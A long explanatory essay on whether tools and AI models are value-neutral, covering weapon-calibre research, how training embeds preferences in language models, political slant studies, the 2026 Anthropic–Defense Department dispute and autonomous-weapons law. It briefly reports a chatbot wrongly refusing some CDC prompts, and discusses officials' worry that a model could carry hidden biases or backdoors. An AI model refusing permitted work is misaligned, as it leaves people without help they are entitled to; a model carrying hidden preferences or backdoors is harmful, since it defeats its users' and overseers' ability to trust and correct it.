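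Morrow suggests that a more realistic model would also include conscience, as a penalty that people feel when they act wrongly. Suppose that 40 of the original 99 points were reluctance to do wrong and 59 were practical trouble. The tool cuts the trouble to 50 and leaves the reluctance at 40, so the total falls to 90. Someone who would gain 95 points by acting wrongly is no longer deterred, even though his conscience is as strong as before.

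The tool has the greatest proportional effect on acts that were previously hard. Cutting the effort from 99 to 90 raises the number of people who act tenfold, from 100 to 1,000. The same nine-point cut from 50 to 41 raises the number by less than a fifth, from 5,000 to 5,900.

These results depend on the even spread of gains. If 100 people would gain 100 and everyone else would gain 20, cutting the effort from 99 to 90 would add nobody, and the causal claim would be true in that town. People who say that a determined killer will always find a way are assuming a population like this one, where a few people are set on the act and making it easier would not tempt anyone else. Some real harms may fit that description, but identifying them requires evidence.

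### Calibre and death in Boston

Gun policy experts disagree sharply about how many killers would use another method if they could not use a gun. In a RAND survey, researchers asked them what share of the gun homicides prevented by a policy would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90% among experts who favoured permissive gun laws and 20% among those who favoured restrictive ones.

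Braga and Cook (2018) report that survey in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, but they studied a narrower question that is easier to answer, whether a gun's calibre (the width of the bullet) affects the chance that a person who is shot dies. About one in six people wounded in criminal shootings in the United States dies. If the slogan is right, the victims who die are mostly those whose attackers were more determined to kill. In 1972 the legal scholar Franklin Zimring found instead that fatal and non-fatal shootings had very similar victims and circumstances, but that larger-calibre guns killed more often. Braga and Cook repeated his analysis with better data.

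They used Boston police files on criminal shootings from 2010 to 2014, which covered 221 killings and 1,012 non-fatal shootings. They drew a random sample of 300 from the non-fatal cases. After exclusions they had 511 victims, and the police had identified the calibre in 367 cases, 183 fatal and 184 non-fatal. The researchers sorted the guns into small (such as .22), medium (such as 9 mm) and large (such as .45).

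Shooters are not assigned guns at random, so Braga and Cook first checked whether calibre was associated with the victim's sex, race, age or criminal record, the motive, whether the shooting was indoors, the number of shots, or the number and location of the wounds. They found no statistically significant association, as would be expected if chance had decided who carried which gun. This let them treat the shootings as a kind of natural experiment.

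They then compared the odds of death, which are the number of victims who died divided by the number who survived. After adjustment for the victim's characteristics, the neighbourhood and whether the shooting was indoors, the odds were 2.25 times as high with a medium-calibre gun as with a small one, and 4.54 times as high with a large one. The margins of error are wide, at 1.37 to 3.70 for medium guns and 2.37 to 8.70 for large ones. Odds ratios also overstate the difference in risk. If one in ten victims of small guns died, an odds ratio of 4.54 would mean that about one in three victims of large guns did. The unadjusted odds ratios are about 1.5 and 3.0, so the adjustment changes the size of the result but not its direction.

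Finally, Braga and Cook simulated what would have happened if every shooter had used a small-calibre gun and everything else had stayed the same. The average predicted probability of death fell from 0.499 to 0.302. Both figures overstate the real risk, because the sample includes nearly all of the dead but fewer than a third of the survivors. Braga and Cook rely on the ratio between the two probabilities, which implies 39.5% fewer gun homicides.

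Braga and Cook say the main challenge to their results is that people determined to kill may choose larger guns, which would make calibre only a sign of intent. They answer that a more determined or more skilful shooter should fire more shots or hit more vital places, and that calibre was not significantly related to either. This is good evidence, but not conclusive. With a few hundred cases, the study could easily have missed a real association, and its estimates did show more head and neck wounds with larger guns, though the difference could be due to chance. But to explain the whole result, the extra determination would have to make shootings much deadlier while having little effect on how many shots people fired or where they hit.

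The study has other limits. The police did not know the calibre in more than a third of the non-fatal cases, and the data come from one city. The simulation also holds the number of shootings fixed, so it cannot show whether people with smaller guns would shoot less often or fire more rounds. Braga and Cook say their finding alone does not show that any particular gun law would be worth its costs.

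The Boston study tests a different part of the causal claim from the invented example, in which the tool changes how many people act. In Boston, the weapon seems to change what happens after they act. Two men can fire the same shot with the same intention, and one becomes a murderer because of the gun he used. This conflicts with the slogan, and also with the common assumption that a victim's death reliably shows what the attacker intended.

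### Weighing the good uses

A count of harmful acts leaves out the good that most tools also do. The philosopher Luciano Floridi tries to account for both in *On Good and Evil* (2023). An expert had told him that AI is neutral, so the problem is misuse, not design. Floridi replies that no technology is neutral, because people always design things for some users and uses rather than others. He compares technology to a ball, which may be at rest because nothing is pushing it or because two equal forces are pushing it from opposite sides. He thinks only the second case can apply to technologies. He calls them "double-charged", with forces towards good and towards evil, and says they look neutral only when the two are close to balance.

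A tool's design usually makes some uses easier than others. It is hard to kill anyone with a child's small, blunt butter knife, whereas a bayonet is long and sharp enough to reach the heart but awkward for spreading anything. Designers can make harm less likely, as they did with microwave ovens that stop when someone opens the door, and as they could with guns that only a verified owner can fire. Floridi concludes that designers bear significant responsibility. He also thinks it is irresponsible to test chatbots or driverless cars on the public and leave the responsibility to users.

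The comparison fails when someone tries to add up the forces. Physicists can add two pushes on a ball because they measure both in the same unit. Heyndels's doubt about adding up values applies here too, since Floridi gives no common unit for good and evil. The lack of a unit matters most for his claim that in digital technology, including AI, the force for good is much stronger than the force for evil. He offers no measurement to support this claim. It is also hard to refute, because he says that digital technologies are a force for good "when properly designed", and anyone can call a harmful system badly designed. His thesis is more useful for comparing two versions of one product. A microwave that stops when the door opens is safer than one that doesn't and cooks just as well, so comparing them requires no common unit for safety and cooking.

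The same problem arises in the invented town. Suppose the tool is a program that recovers lost messages, and 6,000 people use it to recover their own. Subtracting the 900 extra intrusions leaves 5,100, but this number doesn't measure anything. If a typical recovery saves ten minutes and a typical intrusion ruins a friendship, the town may be worse off. If the harm were murder, hardly anyone would think 6,000 recovered messages made up for it.

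Blame depends on more than how much good and harm a program does. Suppose two companies sell this program in two similar towns, and each town has 1,000 intrusions. One company had no reason to expect intrusions, and no safeguard existed. The other had already built the safeguard that sends a code to the owner's phone and raises the effort to 97, but left it out because it slowed down sales. The second company is much more to blame, because it could have prevented 700 intrusions by taking a few seconds of each honest user's time. If the safeguard had locked 2,000 honest people out of their own messages, leaving it out would have been easier to defend. In both towns, the people who read their neighbours' messages chose to do it, so the company's blame does not reduce theirs.

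Morrow similarly denies that inventors are automatically liable if tools are not neutral. Inventors often cannot predict how people will use an invention decades later, alongside other inventions that do not yet exist, and the fear of punishment would discourage useful work. The first reason no longer applies once a company can see the harm its customers are doing.

### Five questions for any case

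These arguments suggest five questions to ask when someone says that a product is only a tool.

1. *What did its makers make it for?* Plans, advertisements and the product itself can all be evidence. A harmful purpose counts against the maker even if few people ever use the product, whereas a good purpose does not excuse harm that the maker could easily have prevented.

2. *Does the feature that helps people do harm have another good reason?* Miller asks this about a feature's justification in order to find the values in an artefact, but it also helps to assign blame. A kitchen knife has to be sharp to cut food. It is harder to find an innocent reason for a program that hides itself from the owner of the phone it runs on.

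3. *How far does it change the likelihood of harm?* The comparison should be with what people would have done without the product, including the other tools they would have used. As the Boston shootings show, it should cover how bad the harm is as well as how often it happens.

4. *Was a safer design available at a tolerable cost?* Courts ask a version of this question in cases about defective products. The cost includes what honest users would lose, as well as what the maker would have to spend.

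5. *Does the maker keep control after supply?* A cutler cannot blunt a knife that is already in somebody's kitchen. A company that runs a program on its own machines can change it tonight, or stop serving a customer who is using it to hurt people, so it remains answerable for what it learns after the sale.

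## Models trained with preferences and limits

A hammer works the same whether someone uses it to drive a nail or to injure a person. A chatbot may help a landlord write a polite rent reminder but refuse to help the same landlord write a threat, and that refusal does not come from the landlord. Some older machines also restrict certain uses. Many photocopiers will not copy banknotes, because manufacturers made them recognize a pattern that central banks print on the notes. But the photocopier's restriction covers only one kind of use, whereas an AI model responds differently to different requests on almost any subject people write about, including subjects its developers never considered.

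### Before the first user arrives

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to describe a general whom some people call a liberator and others a dictator. In the first and longest stage of training, the model learned to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. If 80% of the relevant passages called the general a liberator, a model that predicts well will do the same about 80% of the time. The developers chose which languages, books and websites to include and what to filter out, so they influenced the description even if none of them had heard of the general.

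A model at this stage can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the answers they want. They often also pay people to compare pairs of answers, and use the comparisons to train a second model that scores answers. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If three raters in four prefer a cautious portrait of the general to a blunt one, the cautious portrait scores higher by about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

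The developers then adjust the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. If the strength of the penalty is β, the ideal result of this training multiplies the original odds of the cautious portrait by 3^(1/β). If the chatbot used to write both portraits equally often, then with β at 1 it will write the cautious one three times as often as the blunt one, which matches the raters' preferences. With β at 0.25, it will write the cautious one 81 times as often. The developers' choice of β can therefore turn a moderate majority among the raters into something close to a rule.

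Developers can also write their preferences down. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. A model also makes many of the comparisons between answers that human raters would otherwise make. A principle about fairness can then affect the general's portrait even if the principle doesn't mention generals.

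Refusals largely come from the same kinds of training. The model learns from examples of requests to decline, and then also declines similar requests, sometimes wrongly. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), this happened to the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency suspected malice or even negligence.

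Default instructions, such as the system prompt, determine how a model responds when the user hasn't specified what they want, including the tone of an answer and whether it carries a warning. Users can override many defaults, but the British pension scheme suggests that most won't. These instructions are the part of the process most like the settings on an ordinary tool. The preferences in the weights are harder to find and change, because nobody can read them in the numbers the way they can read a list of rules.

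### Portraits of 3,991 political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models from different makers describe political figures differently. The study was first released as a preprint, and Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that the journal npj Artificial Intelligence has since published it. The published version covers 19 models and 3,991 political figures.

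The researchers asked each model to describe a person and then rate how favourably its own description portrayed that person, in each of the six official languages of the United Nations. They used this method instead of a political questionnaire, which a chatbot may decline to answer. A model that never states a political opinion can still show a slant in which people it describes favourably.

Western and non-Western models disagreed about prominent people on opposing sides of geopolitical conflicts. American models differed among themselves in how they treated figures associated with progressive values. The same model could also portray the same person differently when asked in Chinese than when asked in English.

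These differences do not show that anyone intended them. A Chinese company is likely to train on more Chinese text, hire more Chinese raters and answer to Chinese censors, unlike an American one. Any of these factors could produce the pattern, and only some involve a decision about politics. The effect of language is some evidence against a deliberate party line, since a company that wanted one would presumably want it in every language. The ratings are also imperfect, because a model that grades generously will rate all its portraits as favorable.

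*It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, which includes fine-tuning. It also finds that the language of the prompt amplifies the bias. If that is right, the slant comes from a stage at which people choose examples and reward answers, though they may pass on a slant that nobody intended. Kroes and van de Poel's account would not count an unintended slant as an embodied value, while Klenk's account does not require intention. On either account, the person who asked about the general gets a portrait slanted by other people's choices.

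Buyl and colleagues doubt that regulators could enforce neutrality. Discover Magazine's *AI systems reflect the ideology of their creators, say scientists* reports that they suggest requiring companies to be open about design choices that may affect a model's ideological stance. This seems sensible, because people with different opinions of the general will disagree about which portrait is neutral, but they could all check what instructions the raters received.

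### A conscience for a text game

People usually bring up a model's political slant as a complaint. Torben Swoboda and Lode Lauwaert argue in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* that designers can also give a model good values on purpose. They start from Pitt's own definition of a value, which requires a preference that leads to action. A bridge has no preferences and takes no actions, but an artificial agent, a system that pursues a goal by choosing among actions, must rank the possible results, and its designers can include morality in the ranking.

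Swoboda and Lauwaert look for an internal model that scores the options morally and reliably affects which one the agent picks. Good behaviour alone is not enough for them. A cash machine shows customers their true balance, but only because somebody programmed it to, and it contains no representation of honesty.

Their evidence comes from experiments that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, which used 134 games in which a player reads a story and chooses what happens next. In one scene, a masked hunter holds the player at gunpoint until a friend distracts him. The player can then shoot the hunter, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him, and the game counts getting rid of him as an achievement. The researchers labelled the games for thirteen kinds of wrongdoing, including killing, deception and spying.

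One agent learned by trial and error to collect achievements. A second version had an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on people's judgments about everyday conduct. It scored each available action for immorality, and a high score lowered the reward the agent expected from that action. The agent with the conscience behaved better in ten of the thirteen categories and worse in deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suspect that the conscience's training examples did not clearly mark white lies as wrong, but they lacked the data to check.

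The researchers also tested agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4. They instructed one to be altruistic and not to lie, steal or harm others. It did marginally worse on deception than an agent without those instructions, and better on everything else. The best-behaved agent had the same moral instructions and was also told not to care about achievements, which suggests that pursuing achievements caused some of the wrongdoing.

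One reply is that representing a value is different from holding it. A successful fraudster may understand honesty better than his victims. GPT-4 can write cruel characters as well as kind ones, so it must represent cruelty too, and an instruction to play ruthlessly would probably have made it behave worse. The kindness then seems to belong to whoever wrote the instruction. Swoboda and Lauwaert concede part of this. They don't regard such systems as "full ethical agents", and they accept that nobody knows whether AI could have consciousness or desires.

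The reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the agent is honest in the way a person can be. It does less to defend neutrality, because the artificial conscience changed what the agent did, and that affects the people who deal with such an agent whether or not it cares about them. The experiment with instructions is weaker evidence against neutrality, since the next company to use the model can delete the instructions, while a preference in the weights remains until somebody retrains the model. The games were also a mild test, because nobody was trying to talk the agents out of their good behaviour.

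### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

In 2026, a dispute over who decides what an AI model may do reached two federal courts. It concerned Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic makes for national security users. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using them since March 2025.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Some of these protections also apply to Claude Gov, but its safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot affect the model's behaviour. The Department's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed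 offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Department used the model. The limits caused no trouble for two years. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

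In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January, the Secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. His argument concerned the model's abilities and did not depend on whether the law permits such weapons.

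Anthropic defended the surveillance clause on different grounds. It argued that AI had made possible kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Arithmetic supports the first point. If an analyst can read 500 messages a day, reading ten million takes 20,000 analysts, more than most agencies could hire. A model removes that obstacle. Lawmakers may never have prohibited surveillance on this scale because it wasn't feasible when they wrote the law. Anthropic was therefore denying the causal claim.

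Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

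The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March, the DOD formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that this label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

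### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the Department had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The California case concerned a law that Congress passed after worries about attacks on military networks. That law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a national security system, deliberately build harmful functions into it or otherwise undermine it.

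On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not fit the law, which targets covert acts, because Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Under Secretary Emil Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, writing, "I think we are very close here."

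The other case concerned a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend that designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during a war.

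The court decided the case, No. 26-1049, on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion of Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their conclusion that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk that the Act covers. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the Act's definition of a supply chain risk covered Anthropic.

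The rulings apply different laws, so they do not formally contradict each other. But both courts considered a memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March and reached very different views of the risk. Lin thought the government had no articulable reason to expect sabotage, while the majority in Washington thought the Secretary could act on his own assessment of the danger.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November, and the September ruling stood.

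### Did officials think Claude had preferences of its own?

Most of Michael's memorandum is about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the risk rose when the company insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. These objections don't depend on whether Claude is neutral, since a company that sold the Pentagon trucks could behave the same way.

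But Michael also wrote that the Department would be operating a black box that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor is a secret means of access and implies nothing about the model's values, but a hidden bias is a preference inside the model. Government lawyers later made the worry about bias more explicit, saying that Anthropic might secretly alter a model in advance to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly describes a government concern about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products.

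Officials treated preferences built into Claude as part of the risk, though they mainly feared preferences that Anthropic might add in secret. This concern is incompatible with the claim that tools carry no values, because it assumes that a manufacturer can build its moral judgments into its product.

There was little evidence that Claude itself posed a risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Department has deployed it. The model does not change on its own, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. The government gave up its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect, which left only its distrust of Anthropic.

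That distrust had some technical basis. Testers can check only the situations they think of, so they could miss a preference that appears in one request in a million. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The CDC's experience shows that unwanted refusals happen even without bad intent. A company that has publicly called certain lawful uses unacceptable also has a known motive to train its models against them.

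But the same difficulty applies to every supplier's models, including those whose makers accept all lawful uses. Training leaves preferences in those models too, as the portraits of political figures show, and signing a contract does not remove them. Both sides in the California case accepted that language models can reflect "skewed or mistaken judgments embedded in their training data", and neither defended Claude as a neutral tool. The demand for "all lawful uses" resembled the regulatory claim, since it left the law to restrict uses and gave the supplier no say. However, the government was telling a supplier how to behave, and its own lawyers were arguing that the product might not be neutral.

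### Who should set the limits

Whether Claude is neutral does not settle who should limit its use. In 2016, the drug company Pfizer moved to stop American prisons from using its products in executions. A sedative is about as neutral as a knife, and the executions were lawful, but Pfizer still limited what an elected government could do with its drugs. Someone who believes that Claude has many values could still conclude that elected representatives should choose them.

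The government's best argument is about accountability and certainty. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses". The phrase "mass surveillance" could create such uncertainty. Officers tracing a foreign spy at night might want Claude to search a large set of phone records that includes many Americans', and they may not know whether the contract allows it. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected the Department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, people might die while officials waited for the company's answer.

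Anthropic can reply that it had no way to shut Claude off. An officer who went ahead would have risked a contract dispute, but Claude would have kept running. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. But Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection, and Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop it.

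The first argument for Anthropic's limits is that the company had trained and tested Claude and so knew what it could do. Amodei told the Department that the proposed limits came from an understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Setting limits on that basis is no more an attempt to command the army than an engineer's warning that a bridge cannot carry tanks. This argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, because Claude might be good at reading Americans' messages. On surveillance, Anthropic relied partly on a moral judgment about what the state should do, and a company has no special authority on that question. But requiring only that the use be lawful does not settle the question either when the law is out of date and the department that wants to use the tool is also the first to interpret the law.

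A company can also decline a contract without having any authority over the military. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. An article in Lawfare argues that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", and Lin agreed that it could choose any supplier it liked. The Department answered that ordinary procurement rules would not address cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor and its model was part of another company's product. That is a reason to keep Claude out of certain military systems, but it does not justify Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic, for which the government conceded it had no statutory basis.

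The government therefore has the better claim to decide what the military may do, and Anthropic has a good claim to decide what it will sell. These claims would conflict more sharply if only one company could supply a capability the country needed, but Hegseth told Anthropic that there were many other suppliers. Anthropic could also achieve less by refusing, since the Department could buy a model for mass surveillance elsewhere. Congress could restrict mass surveillance by law whichever model the Department used, and elected representatives would then have set the limit.

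## Autonomous weapons and the line between unlawful weapons and unlawful use

Governments had to decide which weapons to ban and which to allow under rules about their use long before the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over lethal autonomous warfare. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Its sensors measure properties such as heat, shape or speed, and it strikes when the readings match a target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of tank. The person who activates it does not choose the specific target and may not know when or where it will strike.

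The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, takes a broad view of autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It counts landmines as rudimentary examples because they explode when somebody comes near, without anyone deciding to set them off. Many warships also carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

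### Two kinds of illegality

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, has one set of rules about weapons and another about attacks. Michael Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, relied on this difference in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) to answer Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on "killer robots". He wrote that a rifle is a lawful weapon, although a soldier who shoots a civilian with it uses it unlawfully. A biological weapon is unlawful in itself, so an army may not use it even against enemy soldiers.

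A weapon can be unlawful because a treaty bans it or because it breaks a general rule. One rule forbids weapons that by their nature cause suffering with no military purpose, such as bombs designed so that surgeons struggle to find the fragments. Another forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target, or whose effects nobody can limit, such as a disease that spreads from soldiers to civilians.

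Schmitt's example of a lawful weapon used unlawfully is the SCUD missile, which Iraq fired during the Gulf War of 1990–91. The SCUD was inaccurate, but Iraq could have used it lawfully against troops in open desert, so the missile itself was lawful. Firing it at cities was unlawful, even though they contained military targets, because it was not accurate enough to hit those targets reliably.

The distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful use builds a limited form of neutrality into the law. Lawyers who review a new weapon consider its normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse any weapon. This approach is close to the regulatory claim that law should restrict harmful uses and leave tools alone, but it makes an exception for tools with no acceptable use. It does not depend on the value claim, because a reviewer has to find out what a weapon can do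 but need not decide whether an object can itself be cruel.

How far the law treats autonomous weapons as neutral depends on how strictly lawyers apply the test for indiscriminate weapons. Schmitt says that an autonomous weapon is indiscriminate in itself only if its intended use includes no circumstances in which an army could use it discriminately. The ICRC says that an army must be able to use it lawfully in *all* the normal or expected circumstances. Suppose a machine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, and its makers intend it for both empty desert and farmland. It passes Schmitt's test because an army could use it discriminately in the desert, but fails the ICRC's because its expected use also includes farmland, where it could not distinguish farmers from soldiers. In practice the two positions are closer than this suggests, because Schmitt accepts that a weapon for use against people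 in cities must either be able to tell fighters from civilians or have limits that keep it away from civilians.

### Bans that go further

States have also banned weapons that the general rules might have allowed. An army could use mines lawfully by fencing off a minefield, guarding it and removing the mines afterwards, so in 1980 states agreed to restrict mines without banning them. In 1996 they added detailed requirements for fencing and monitoring, and limits on how long mines stay active. The following year, a large majority of states decided that this was not enough and banned mines designed to be set off by a person, but not those designed for use against vehicles. They based the ban on how armies were using mines and how many civilians were dying, even though a careful army could use them well.

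The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over an area, also departs from the view that tools are neutral, but it complicates the case against autonomous weapons. It exempts a weapon with fewer than ten small bombs if each can detect and attack a single object and can destroy or deactivate itself. The states that wrote this exemption thought a bomb that finds its own target could be safer for civilians than one that does not.

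In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in battle. The ICRC regards such early bans as the most successful kind, because they prevent suffering and no army has to give up a weapon it relies on. Schmitt cites the same ban as a rare exception that put armies at little disadvantage, since lasers that blind temporarily can usually do the same job. Both may be right, but the ban is then a weak precedent for autonomous weapons, because armies are investing heavily in them and do not regard them as easy to replace.

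Schmitt also called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapons had "even left the drawing board". That argument has become less convincing. The ICRC now describes weapons with increasing autonomy as a fact of current conflicts, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article that opposes blanket bans, reports their broad use in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

### Duties that bind people

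Schmitt opens his article with a line attributed to the Roman philosopher Seneca: "A sword is never a killer, it is a tool in the killer's hands." The United States has made a legal version of this argument for years. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a US paper for talks in Geneva, says that commanders must distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive harm, and that the weapon need not make these judgments. Armies have used homing missiles for decades without requiring the missiles to determine whether their targets are lawful.

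Section 6.5.9 of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, on autonomy, takes the same position. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States quoted the manual's statement that the law "does not require weapons to make legal determinations". It added that the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, and that the sophistication of the weapon's software matters no more legally than whether a rocket burns solid or liquid fuel. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly says that the core of the rule protecting civilians regulates how weapons are used, although the treaty article it quotes also covers weapons that nobody can direct at a military target.

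The law places duties on people and states rather than on weapons, but that is not an argument against new rules, because every weapons treaty works this way. The landmine ban forbids governments to use, make or stockpile mines. A traffic code similarly binds drivers and manufacturers, and can still require every car to have brakes. Opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons have to argue that existing duties are sufficient or that a ban would do harm, and the United States argues both.

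The 2024 United States submission calls autonomous weapons "fundamentally different from other weapons" because operators can rely on them to select targets. Engineers therefore make some decisions about targets while developing the weapon, and may need to consider how to reduce civilian deaths. The 2017 paper says that people who do wrong while developing or testing a weapon could be held to account, at least under domestic law. Both points are incompatible with the responsibility claim, that users alone answer for harm. The United States and six allies have also proposed rules that would prohibit designing an autonomous weapon to target civilians, to carry out attacks that would invariably do excessive harm to them, or to carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible.

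Supporters of a treaty also hold that people are responsible for how weapons are used. Damien Cottier, a Swiss politician, drafted a resolution on autonomous weapons for a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. It says that a person who uses such a weapon to commit a war crime is the criminal, and the weapon is "the tool". Yet *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023) recommends a binding treaty in the long term. The ICRC also insists that the decision to launch an attack is always a human one.

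In 2019, states at the Geneva talks put this shared premise into eleven guiding principles. One is that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that the technology should not be anthropomorphized. The United States reads the principles to mean that existing law applies and that states should clarify how. Its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) says that the law's requirements often depend on how people use "weapons or tools".

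In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, agrees that machines cannot be accountable. He criticises fellow campaigners for saying that machines will fail to apply the law, since the law never required machines to apply it. But he points out that an army could authorise a system with so much freedom to act that its commander is accountable on paper without being "reasonably responsible" for what it does. To prevent this, the army would have to limit what the system may do.

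### When everyone was careful

The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed the related problem of the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be blamed. *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience and chooses for itself, they could neither predict nor control the choice. The officer who sent it out did not order the killing. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so armies should not use such weapons.

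Human Rights Watch made a similar claim in 2012, and Schmitt replied that the law already covers it. Anyone who programs a weapon to take actions that amount to war crimes is guilty of those crimes, he argued, and so is a commander who knew or should have known of the programming and did nothing. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into an area full of them has carried out an indiscriminate attack, and officers who ordered it or failed to stop it are also guilty.

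These answers work for cases in which somebody did something wrong. Sparrow's case is harder because everybody may have been careful. The United States says that "mere accidents or equipment malfunctions" do not violate the law of war even when civilians die, and that commanders must be judged on what they could have known at the time. So if a weapon fails in a way nobody could have expected, no person has committed a crime. The United States also points out that a state is responsible for what its armed forces do with these weapons. A state can investigate a killing and pay the victims' families, but that would not satisfy Sparrow, who was looking for a person who deserves the blame.

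Ordinary weapons leave gaps like this too. A bomb with a faulty fin may fall on a house although the crew aimed it properly. Autonomy changes how often such failures may happen and how much anyone can know about them beforehand. Suppose tests show that a weapon mistakes a tractor for a tank once in every 200 encounters, and an officer sends it across farmland where it will encounter 400 tractors. The officer should expect it to attack about two of them, and so has to answer for accepting that risk, just as an artillery officer would. If nobody knows the error rate because the software keeps learning in the field, sending the weapon out is reckless in itself.

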